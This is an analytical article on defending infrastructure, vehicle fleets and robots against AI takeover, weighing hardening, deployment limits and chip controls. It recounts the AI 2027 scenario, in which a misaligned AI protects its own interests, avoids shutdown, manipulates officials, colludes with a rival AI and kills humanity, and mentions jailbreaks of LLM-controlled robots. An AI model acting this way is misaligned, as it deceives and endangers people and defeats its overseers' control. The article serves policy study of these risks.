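# Protecting Infrastructure and Autonomous Machines Against AI Takeover

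## How software comes to control machines

Protection against AI takeover is a field of AI safety and security policy. An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains power over human affairs that people cannot take back. It is the extreme form of loss of control, the wider condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Neither term implies malice, since a system with badly specified goals and enough reach could cause either.

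Most work on preventing AI takeover deals with how developers train, test and monitor AI systems. A smaller body of work deals with the machines an AI could use. An AI that exists only as software can write, persuade, trade and break into computers, but it can cut off a city's water or move a truck only if the pumps or the truck act on its commands. Physical leverage is the ability to cause or withhold effects in the physical world through machines one controls. Withholding effects matters as much as causing them, because whoever can keep a pump switched off has leverage over everyone who drinks the water.

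Hardening and deployment limits can both reduce the leverage a hostile AI could gain from machines. Hardening makes a system more difficult to break into, or less harmful once someone has broken in. A deployment limit restricts how many machines of a kind people may use, where they may use them, or what capabilities the machines may have. Hardening requires money and makes systems less convenient to use, while a deployment limit means losing the work that the missing machines would have done. How commands reach a machine determines what either measure would deny a hostile AI.

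### From an office computer to a pump

A waterworks has an office network for email, billing and planning. It also has operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run the physical equipment. The programmable logic controller (PLC), at the far end of the OT network, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, motors or breakers.

Suppose a planner wants a tank fuller at night, when electricity is cheap. She enters a new target level on her office computer. The request passes through the OT network to a server in the control room, where software shows operators the state of the plant and stores its settings. The server sends the new target to the PLC. Usually many times a second, the PLC runs a short program that reads the water level, compares it with the target, and sets an output to on or off. If the water is too low, the output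 closes a switch in the motor's circuit and the pump starts. When the sensor shows that the water has risen enough, the program stops the pump. Engineers call the sensor, PLC and pump together a control loop.

A false command would have to travel the same path, and it should meet several barriers. One is segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in on one part does not give access to the others. Here, a firewall between the office and the plant lets through only the connections on an approved list. The strictest version is an air gap, with no connection at all. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that the air gap disappeared long ago in the vast majority of plants. Many operators nonetheless believe they have one. Harrington advises operators to list every way in (devices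 at the network's edge, cloud services, internet links, cross-connections with the office), remove those the plant can do without, and put a firewall on each of the rest.

Companies, however, have commercial reasons to connect office IT with OT. The trade site ProcessOnline, in *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, lists the merging of the two among the year's trends, because live data exchange makes factory robots more versatile. So a plant that cuts a connection for security usually gives up something it was using.

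Authentication checks that the sender of a command is who the message claims and has the right to give it. People authenticate with passwords, and machines with cryptographic keys. Many older PLCs skip this check and act on any correctly formed message, because their designers assumed that only staff could reach the network. An intruder who gets past the firewall at such a plant faces few other safeguards. Where a plant does use authentication, an intruder with an employee's stolen login may get past both it and the firewall, as the employee would.

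The last barrier consists of safety devices that work without software. A relief valve opens when the water pressure overcomes a spring. A float switch in the motor's own circuit cuts the power when the tank is full, whatever output the PLC has set. Because of these devices, a false command does not necessarily burst a pipe. However, some plants also run their safety functions on programmable controllers, where software can interfere with them. Nearly all safety devices work by stopping equipment, which protects the pump, the pipe and the people nearby but does not help a town whose pump an intruder has switched off. To restore the supply, the operator needs local controls that work without the network and staff who can run the equipment by hand.

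Few known cyberattacks affect physical equipment. Waterfall Security Solutions, a company that sells operational technology security, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. The count omits attacks that never came to light, but Waterfall has no commercial reason to understate the danger. Dragos, another vendor, reports that several groups that used to just look around after breaking in now map control loops, tamper with engineering workstations, and copy configuration files and alarm data. Dragos infers that these groups are preparing to act. That inference also helps Dragos sell its services, but the documented thefts do include the kind of material an attacker would need to disrupt a physical process deliberately.

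### From an update server to a fleet

Waterworks have different pumps, programs and passwords, so an intruder who has taken over one has to start again at the next. Vehicles and robots from one maker differ much less. The many vehicles, drones or robots in a fleet run the same software and get their updates from the same place.

The command path begins when an engineer finishes a new version of the driving software. The maker's systems turn it into an installable file and attach a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The file goes to an update server. Each vehicle contacts the server, downloads the file, checks the signature, installs the software and restarts. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) also depend on fleet monitoring, geofencing (software that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area) and remote assistance by staff, according to the market researchers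 Berg Insight in ITWeb's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*. Each of these services is another connection between one office and every car.

The signature stops the cars from installing files sent by strangers. It proves that a file came through the holder of the key, but not that the contents are safe. If someone gains control of the key, or of the system that prepares files for signing, they can send harmful software that every vehicle's check will accept. A single weak point at the maker can therefore compromise thousands of machines, even if their owners have made no mistake. Makers can reduce the damage by releasing an update to a few vehicles first and watching them, though this works less well for faults that take longer to appear.

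A fleet can also fail together without any attack. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police described a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a built-in rule to stop in place. It also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu has not confirmed that account. Service resumed in August, only in outlying districts, and Baidu had still not published the cause in early September,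 according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The Wuhan incident is decent evidence that one shared fault can stop a hundred cars at once, but not that an outsider could steer them. If the commentary is right about the cause, the cars fell back on stopping, as the float switch does, and that is not obviously the safe choice on a ring road at night. Chinese regulators seem to have drawn a similar lesson. A draft national standard from June 2026, described by 凤凰网, would require a vehicle's own system to respond sensibly when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule would also make it harder to paralyse a fleet by attacking its servers, but it would not protect against a bad update, because an update changes the vehicle's own system.

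The two command paths meet in places, so someone who can switch off a city's power grid can apparently also stop some of its traffic. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of the cars run by Waymo, the American robotaxi company. According to FintecDaily, the traffic lights had gone dark and the cars followed their rule for such cases.

### Control by break-in and control by consent

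Everything so far has concerned unauthorised control, which someone gains by breaking in. Delegated control is control that the operator has given to an AI system, for instance to an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools or machines. If an agent schedules a waterworks' pumps, the operator has given it a valid login and added it to the firewall's allowlist, so segmentation and authentication don't block its commands.

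An operator can put an AI agent in charge of a machine that has no AI of its own, such as a plain industrial arm, by connecting the agent to the machine's controller. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot by its ability to sense itself or its surroundings and to produce physical effects. It notes that many robots contain no AI, including early robot vacuum cleaners and some robots that surgeons operate from a console. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes industrial arms as machines without autonomy or reasoning of their own, and reserves the term "embodied AI" for systems that combine a body with an AI able to perceive, learn and act. Anyone who buys and uses such a system delegates some control to the AI built into it.

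Hardening works against unauthorised control, but most of it does not help against an AI that operators have willingly put in control, because that AI already has authorised access. Relief valves still help because they open regardless of who sent the command, and segmentation can keep an AI that runs one plant from reaching the next. Deployment limits can work against both kinds of control, because an intruder cannot seize a machine that was never installed, and an operator cannot hand it over. These limits can restrict the number of machines or be built into the hardware, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone. A limit that exists only in software is less reliable because it can be changed. For example, a geofence keeps a car inside its district only until someone changes the geofence, and the update path offers a way to do that in every car.

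The two kinds of control can overlap in practice. Perlo and colleagues review experiments in which researchers "jailbroke" robots that run on language models, getting the models to disregard their safety rules. They warn that an attacker could use this method to cause deliberate collisions with people. The operator had delegated control to the model, and an outsider then took it over by supplying text or images. Delegation thus adds a way in that older barriers, such as firewalls, do not cover.

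### Who gives the commands

The source of a hostile command matters too, because different restraints apply to different actors. A person who uses AI to attack still has motives and something to lose. Harrington argues in TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in physical destruction because it is bad for business. The prospect of retaliation in kind probably restrains states, according to the same article. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that knowledge of control loops, which once required a well-funded state team, is becoming available to anyone determined enough to feed manuals and technical drawings into an AI model. Attackers have already used AI against waterworks and factory controllers, but hardening is still the right kind of defence because these attackers are outside the system and have to get in.

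An AI attacking without human direction would face the same barriers but different restraints. Nobody can arrest it, and the threat of retaliation works only if people can reach something it values. Its electricity supply may be one such thing, since software runs in data centres and an AI that wrecked the grid could cut off its own power. Defenders should not rely on this dependence to prevent an attack, but it makes an AI's likely targets different from a saboteur's.

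An AI that has been given control of machines does not need to break in. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, people willingly hand over machines in large numbers. The danger then depends on what the operator connected to the AI, whether staff can still take over, and how much the AI could do before anyone noticed. An AI that runs a warehouse with the operator's consent could later use that position to break into a supplier's network, and hardening against intrusion would then matter again.

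### How many machines there are

Factory robots far outnumber robotaxis and humanoids, though many have no autonomy. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. These robots are strong, but they are bolted to the floors of many separate factories. An attacker would have to reach each factory separately unless the robots' makers or owners connect them to common services, and the merging of IT and OT makes such connections more likely.

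Robotaxis are few by comparison and far more concentrated. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Autonomous vehicles*, counted 8,000 in around 20 cities in 2025, more than double the previous year. Berg Insight's figure in ITWeb is lower, 6,500 at the end of 2025, though the two may define robotaxis differently. A handful of companies run most of them. Waymo alone had 4,000 in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million robotaxis worldwide by 2036, but a market researcher's ten-year projection should be treated with caution. The growth of individual fleets is better established and matters more for physical leverage, because the size of a fleet determines how many vehicles one bad update could reach.

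Humanoid robots are still rare. Commercial and professional buyers bought about 7,000 full-size ones, taller than 140 centimetres, in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. This is the number sold, which may differ from the number in use, and the federation warns that its service-robot figures come from a sample of suppliers. Most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the count excludes consumer and military models, and many buyers wanted the robots for research or to collect training data. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, have single- or double-digit numbers of them in a plant. Bank of America's analysts expect shipments of 90,000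 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, so a limit on humanoids would for now affect planned robots more than existing ones. Household and other consumer robots are far more common, with almost 34.2 million sold in 2025, but controlling a fleet of robot vacuum cleaners would give anyone little leverage.

Drones are the hardest to count because civil registers commonly leave out the smallest aircraft and armies rarely publish what they hold or lose. Stanford University's review does show how their design is changing. In Ukraine and elsewhere, jamming cuts the radio link between operator and drone, and armies respond either with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the aircraft or with more autonomy on board, so that the drone can navigate and recognise targets by itself. A drone that needs no link is harder for an enemy to stop and, unless its makers provide another means of recall, harder for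 its owner to stop too.

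## AI 2027 and whether an AI would need machines to take over

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI taking over the world with machines that people gave it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors publish forecasts as the AI Futures Project. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and gave it two endings. People stay in control in the "slowdown" ending, but in the "race" ending they lose control while the AI still has hardly any robots.

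### How the AI gets its factories

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, has goals that differ from the ones the company tried to give it. Researchers find evidence of this, but it is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A joint committee of company and government members votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

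Agent-5 gains influence by giving officials better advice than their staff can, and within months most senior people in government rely on it. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. People can still switch Agent-5 off, so it avoids an open coup, but those with the authority to shut it down no longer see a reason to.

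In AI 2027, the factories go up in 2028. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using its own AI to build drones, robots and missiles, while China's AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Generals set aside their discomfort with removing humans from decisions. Both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors supply trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

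That rate, 12 million a year, is about 20 times the number of industrial robots that the world's factories installed in 2025. In AI 2027, the AI reaches it by converting existing plants, as governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. AI 2027 estimates that a fully automatic robot economy would double in about a year, and faster while it could still trade with the human one. One of its reference points is that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak support for the estimate, because a car factory doesn't make car factories, and it buys its steel, chips and machine tools from suppliers that would all have to grow at the same pace. AI 2027 acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict, though most of the alternatives it discusses are faster.

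In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, and both governments install it, believing it will serve both countries. More zones open around the world. By late that year only a few niche human industries still supply the robot economy, so the AI stops needing people at roughly this point. It still waits, because more power makes success more certain. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. In a shorter summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI also releases the weapon once people have built enough robots for it.

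The AI in AI 2027 gets its factories almost without breaking into anything, so hardening infrastructure would have done little to stop it. A limit on deploying robots or AI-run factories could have held it back a great deal, but the same governments that waived the rules would have had to enforce the limit.

AI 2027 treats the later part of its story as much less reliable than the earlier part. Its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends. From late 2027 they are guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than any person, which it compares to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their median estimates were somewhat later. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder"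 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The scenario puts a comparable milestone in March 2027, so Kokotajlo's revised median is still more than a year later. If every later event slipped by the same amount, the million robots a month would arrive in early 2030, but there is no strong reason to delay the factories along with the software. The revision rests partly on new measurements of the length of computer tasks that AI systems can complete, which are weak evidence of how fast anyone can build robots.

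### The argument from dependence

Kokotajlo and colleagues have their AI wait for robots because acting without them would destroy its own supply of power and chips. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, made the end of this dependence a milestone to forecast. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain the AI systems. Such a population would have to repair its power lines and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations.

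The case for denying machines to AI builds on this, and it has five steps:

1. An AI runs on chips, and chips need electricity, cooling, repair and eventually replacement.
2. People do most of that work today.
3. An AI that lost those people before machines could replace them would shut down.
4. Only large numbers of capable robots could replace them.
5. Limiting those robots therefore prolongs the time in which an AI needs people, and in which people can stop it by withholding their work.

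The first two steps are hard to dispute, though nobody knows how many people are involved. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and said she wanted someone to map the whole chain and count the people in it. Lee expects the number to stay high because the work is so scattered. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the one task in a hundred that the machines cannot. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

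The third step gives an AI a reason not to kill everyone, but takeover doesn't require killing anyone. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for important physical tasks. A dictator also depends on farmers and electricians, yet can rule them for decades because each of them has more to lose from refusing than the dictator does. An AI's dependence on people gives them power over it only if enough of them can jointly refuse to work.

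*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies the same dependence. It examines three possible routes to extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. It lists four things an AI would need to drive humanity extinct: the aim of doing so, a connection to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and do not notice, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Limits on robots mainly affect the last of these, and hardening affects the connection to physical systems. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the RAND researchers judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself, but could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems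 and let it make decisions.

### Hired, deceived and threatened people

An AI without robots might get people to do physical work for it. Lee had argued in an earlier essay that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. A reader commenting on Lee's publication, Understanding AI, replied that he himself could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. An AI could presumably do the same. If a law stopped it from spending money, it could break into someone's email and blackmail them. A second reader described a warehouse where workers pick and pack goods as a computer directs. Whoever controlled the computer could send anything in stock to anyone, and the staff would have no reason to be suspicious.

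Lee responded by asking what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would do next if it wanted an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Some of the workers would realise what they were building and report it. Building on a deserted island would avoid the problem of neighbours, but the island would first need a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

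This is a good answer to a secret build-up, but it doesn't rule out smaller operations, since a few deceived people are enough to move a parcel or sabotage a substation. A few people can also do more when the machines around them already do much of the work, which is why Cotra cares how many people AI systems need to keep running. She argues that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time.

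Cotra and Lee agree that well before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. This possibility weakens the dependence argument. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people at a reasonable cost. He hopes that nobody would tolerate it, but in the "race" ending people accept something very similar because the pay is excellent. They work openly, so suspicious neighbours have no secret to discover, and Lee's factory inspector helps only where the authorities would object to what he finds.

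### Governments and companies that hand machines over

The more serious difficulty for the dependence argument is that the authorities may not object. The argument's fifth step says that a limit on robots keeps people able to stop an AI. In the scenario, people can stop the AI until at least the end of 2027, but they choose not to. A cap on robots in 2026 would have kept them able to stop it for longer, but it would not have changed their decision, and officials who trusted Agent-5 would probably have lifted the cap when it asked.

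AI's dependence on people could shrink without any AI persuading anyone. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as soon as AI systems can do it, because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which sells little directly to consumers and faces few rules. She may be too confident about power stations and mines, which face many more rules than software companies do. Still, the incentive to automate applies even to companies that have never thought about takeover.

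Lee's position is closer to this than his scepticism suggests. A reader described a slow takeover in which AI systems already ran the networks and weapons before anybody noticed. A reply in the thread, evidently from Lee, called this entirely plausible and said the right response is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. Another reader pointed out that keeping AI out of the physical world would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could produce. That reader thought it would be cheaper to build AI whose goals match people's, but admitted that nobody yet knows how. Neither side estimated the costs. A narrow limit that kept AI from running power grids alone would cost far less than a general limit on robots, but it would also leave the AI with far more machines.

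### Weapons that need few machines

A biological weapon can kill enormous numbers of people without robots, so limits on robots would not prevent an AI from making such a weapon. The limits might, however, affect whether an AI would have a reason to use it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's systems can already help design biological weapons in 2027, but the takeover AI waits until 2030, when robots can run the economy it depends on.

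If the AI had acted in 2027, it would have destroyed itself without necessarily killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. These survivors would be scattered and unable to operate chip factories, but some of them could reach a data centre and cut its cables. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the extinction report, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction would not be easy, partly because so many people would survive such a disease.

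Dependence on human workers restrains an AI only if it wants to keep existing and judges its situation correctly. An AI that had a short-term goal and did not care what happened to it afterwards would have no reason to wait for robots. An AI that only threatened to release a disease would have no reason to wait either, because the workforce would survive if the threat worked. Dependence also might not deter a person from using AI to make a weapon, since some people have wanted mass death even though they relied on the power grid like everyone else. Robots hardly matter in any of these cases, and the useful defences are in laboratories, DNA suppliers and public health.

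Cotra describes another way an AI could do without robots. A very capable AI in a data centre might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and use these to replace the human economy without building a humanoid. She does not think anyone can give this a very low probability. Lee does not rule it out either, but expects that it could take decades. If it happened sooner, a cap on robots would not have slowed the technology the AI used.

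### Lee's case that the physical world is the limit

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, on Understanding AI, Lee reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Lee accepts that AI may soon surpass people in intelligence and that nobody can reliably train it to be good, but he rejects the claim that intelligence would bring great power over the physical world. He argues that living things, wars and elections are so complex that even the cleverest mind has to experiment, which takes time and equipment. He notes that the book itself describes evolution as a process whose results no one can predict, however clever they are, and he questions how an AI could then work out in a week how to design new life forms.

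He also denies that intelligence easily turns into power. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI would start with almost nothing against governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing were cleverer than the leaders they served in the Second World War, but neither ended up in charge. Finally, people would have AI of their own, so the best AI would be competing against humans advised by the second-best.

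*AI 2027*, which appeared before Lee's review, contains possible replies to the last two points. Its leading AI, Agent-5, gets the resources it lacks by asking the people who have them. The second-best AI, a Chinese system called DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but makes a deal with it against the humans instead of warning anyone. *AI 2027* stipulates both events, so it is not evidence that either would happen. It does show that Lee's argument relies on resource owners being wary and on the advisers being loyal, and the physical world guarantees neither.

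Lee's evidence about speed is stronger. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he visited a university where small Starship robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. He expects humanoids to be harder, because engineers cannot yet match the dense touch sensors in a human hand, and a prototype robot may need repair after a few days while a human body works for decades. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* adds that researchers can test improvements to an AI model entirely on a computer, but must test improvements to a robot in the real world, slowly and at some expense.

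Cotra replies that robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI would very quickly make existing robots useful. Software was also the main obstacle for driverless cars. Clara Collier, who moderated their conversation, suggests that companies have a much stronger financial incentive to automate chip factories than to deliver lunches by robot, and Cotra agrees that automating chip work would be quite profitable. Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

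The value of a limit on robots depends on which forecast is right. If Lee is right, robots will arrive slowly with or without a limit, so for a long time a limit would add little safety and prevent little useful work. If Cotra is right, a limit could prevent a rapid loss of human leverage, but it would also forbid machines that were about to do a great deal of valuable work. Arguments that assume a limit would have large benefits and trivial downsides therefore combine the benefits from Cotra's forecast with the downsides from Lee's.

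### A robot stock that doubles every year

A simple calculation can show how much time a cap would buy. Let N₀ be the number of robots at the start and g the number of times the stock doubles each year. After t years the stock is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(g × t)

and it reaches a given total T after

t = log₂(T ÷ N₀) ÷ g years.

If there are 10,000 capable robots today and the number doubles every year (g = 1), there will be 10.24 million after ten years. That total is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many robots an AI would need to operate without people, but it is a reasonable order of magnitude given Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs now.

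| Starting stock | Growth | Years to reach 10.24 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doubles every year | 10 |
| 5,000 | doubles every year | 11 |
| 1,000 | doubles every year | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | grows 50 per cent a year | 17.1 |
| 10,000 | doubles every two years | 20 |

Halving the starting stock delays any given total by exactly one year. Even scrapping nine robots in ten buys only 3.3 years. Halving g, so that the stock doubles every two years, doubles the whole waiting time from 10 years to 20. (Halving g is a stricter measure than halving the percentage growth rate. Doubling every two years means growing about 41 per cent a year, while 50 per cent a year gets there in 17.)

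By the same formula, increasing T from 10 million robots to 100 million would delay the date by only 3.3 years. A regulator would therefore learn more about timing by measuring how fast robot production grows than by counting the people in the chip industry. Lee objects that no such growth has begun, because the humanoids on sale today can't do the work. He accepts that once makers are scaling up a good design, output and cost follow a fairly predictable curve.

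Annual doubling is fast but not outlandish. Bank of America's forecast of humanoid shipments up to 2030 implies a doubling about every 13 months. At its 2025 growth rate of 9 per cent, the stock of industrial robots would double in eight years. Halving a stock once sets its growth back by one doubling time, so at those rates it would gain eight years for industrial robots and just over one for humanoids. If robot factories doubled in weeks, as Kokotajlo and colleagues consider possible in the long run, the same cut would gain a few weeks. Cuts therefore gain the most time while growth is slow, which is also when they seem least necessary.

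Breakdowns slow the growth in the number of robots. Suppose makers build as many robots each year as already exist. If none break, the stock doubles. If half of the old ones wear out during the year, it grows by only 50 per cent, and the wait in the example rises from 10 years to 17. The unreliable elbows and motors that Lee describes can therefore matter more than a large one-off cut, and limiting the production of spare parts might slow a hostile AI more than limiting the production of new robots.

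Unlike either kind of slowdown, a ceiling of a million robots in the example would keep the stock at a million for as long as the rule held. If governments then lifted it and yearly doubling resumed, the stock would reach 10.24 million in 3.4 years. Growth could be faster by then, though, because the robots in *AI 2027* come from converted factories, and a country with a strict cap on robots could still have plenty of car plants to convert. A ceiling that covered robots in use but not the capacity to build them might therefore give much less than 3.4 years of warning.

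Capping the number of robots also doesn't stop existing ones from becoming more capable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues that more accurate computer simulations could supply the training data to realise nearly the full potential of existing robots, and that AI could help write those simulations. If that happened, a million robots would become far more useful to whoever controlled them, even if no more were built.

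One of Lee's readers therefore proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity instead, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought a ban unnecessary if on-site operators controlled the repair robots, with perhaps ten robots each, and nothing on the internet could command them. The first reader replied that inspectors can see whether a robot has capable hands but cannot easily tell whether it has a hidden wireless connection. He accepted that his ban would have a huge economic cost and would need worldwide enforcement, since any country that ignored it would gain an advantage. If Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains, dexterity might also be harder to see than he supposed, because new software could make a clumsy robot skilful overnight.

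### Controlling chips instead of robots

The AI Futures Project has since proposed Plan A, a way to avoid the "race" ending. The plan, which *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander introduced in July 2026, is an agreement between the United States and China that would work even if each expected the other to cheat. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and put all of them in secure data centres that each side could audit. None of these steps limits robots or factories.

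Plan A restricts chips because an AI needs them to run, which is the first step of the dependence argument. This is more practical than restricting robots. Alexander notes that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the two countries or in states close to them. Robots come from many more makers, and car plants might start making them too. Chip controls would also apply to an AI that used hired people or biological weapons, which limits on robots would do little to prevent. But they would not disconnect machines that operators had already connected to an AI in an approved data centre. If that AI turned out to be hostile, what it could do would depend on how many machines it controlled and whether people could still run them without it.

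## The US power grid and the $100 billion blackout study

An AI that controlled a power grid would have leverage over almost everything else, because water pumps, phone networks and hospitals all need electricity. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much an attacker would have to do to cause $100 billion of damage by hacking the American grid. The estimate depends on how grids fail and how engineers restart them.

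### How a grid fails and recovers

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. If they produce too little, the generators slow slightly and the frequency of the current falls below the US standard of 60 cycles per second. Control systems correct small deviations within seconds by adjusting the output of some generators. To plan further ahead, operators rely on forecasts. According to *AI for the Grid*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts for the next minutes and hours help them match supply to demand, and they use forecasts for the coming days to decide how much reserve capacity to schedule.

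Relays protect grid equipment by disconnecting a line or generator when they sense a dangerous current, voltage or frequency. The power that the line carried then moves to the remaining lines, and if one of those overloads, its relay disconnects it too. A local fault can cascade across several states this way. In August 2003, an accidental blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada after power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms.

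Restarting a grid after a blackout is slow because most power stations need outside electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers begin with the few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants, and use them to start the others, a procedure called a black start. They reconnect customers in small blocks, since too much demand at once would bring the network down again. Even so, most customers in 2003 had power back within two days, largely because the relays had disconnected the equipment before it was damaged.

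Damaged equipment takes far longer to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that new transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and homes, can take years to arrive. Large ones also need special vehicles to move them and trained crews to install them. However, losing some transformers does not necessarily cause a blackout. In 2013, attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a California substation, according to a National Academies report, but operators routed power around it.

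### What $100 billion of damage would take

AI companies need to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify costly safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says each of its member companies has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. GovAI asked whether a $100 billion attack on the grid would make a good threshold.

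It estimates that such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is 700 million person-days at about $143 each. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports a similar estimate from the security vendor Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group, who put the loss at nearly $39 million a day for every 100,000 customers. A utility's customer is usually a household, so if each contains 2.5 people, the loss is about $156 per person-day.

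GovAI calculates that this would be four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. In the best-known case, intruders attacked three regional distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of each other on 23 December 2015. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts. About 225,000 customers lost power, though early reports put the number at 80,000. An American government team also arrived at 225,000 by interviewing the companies, but could not independently review the technical evidence, according to its alert on the website of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

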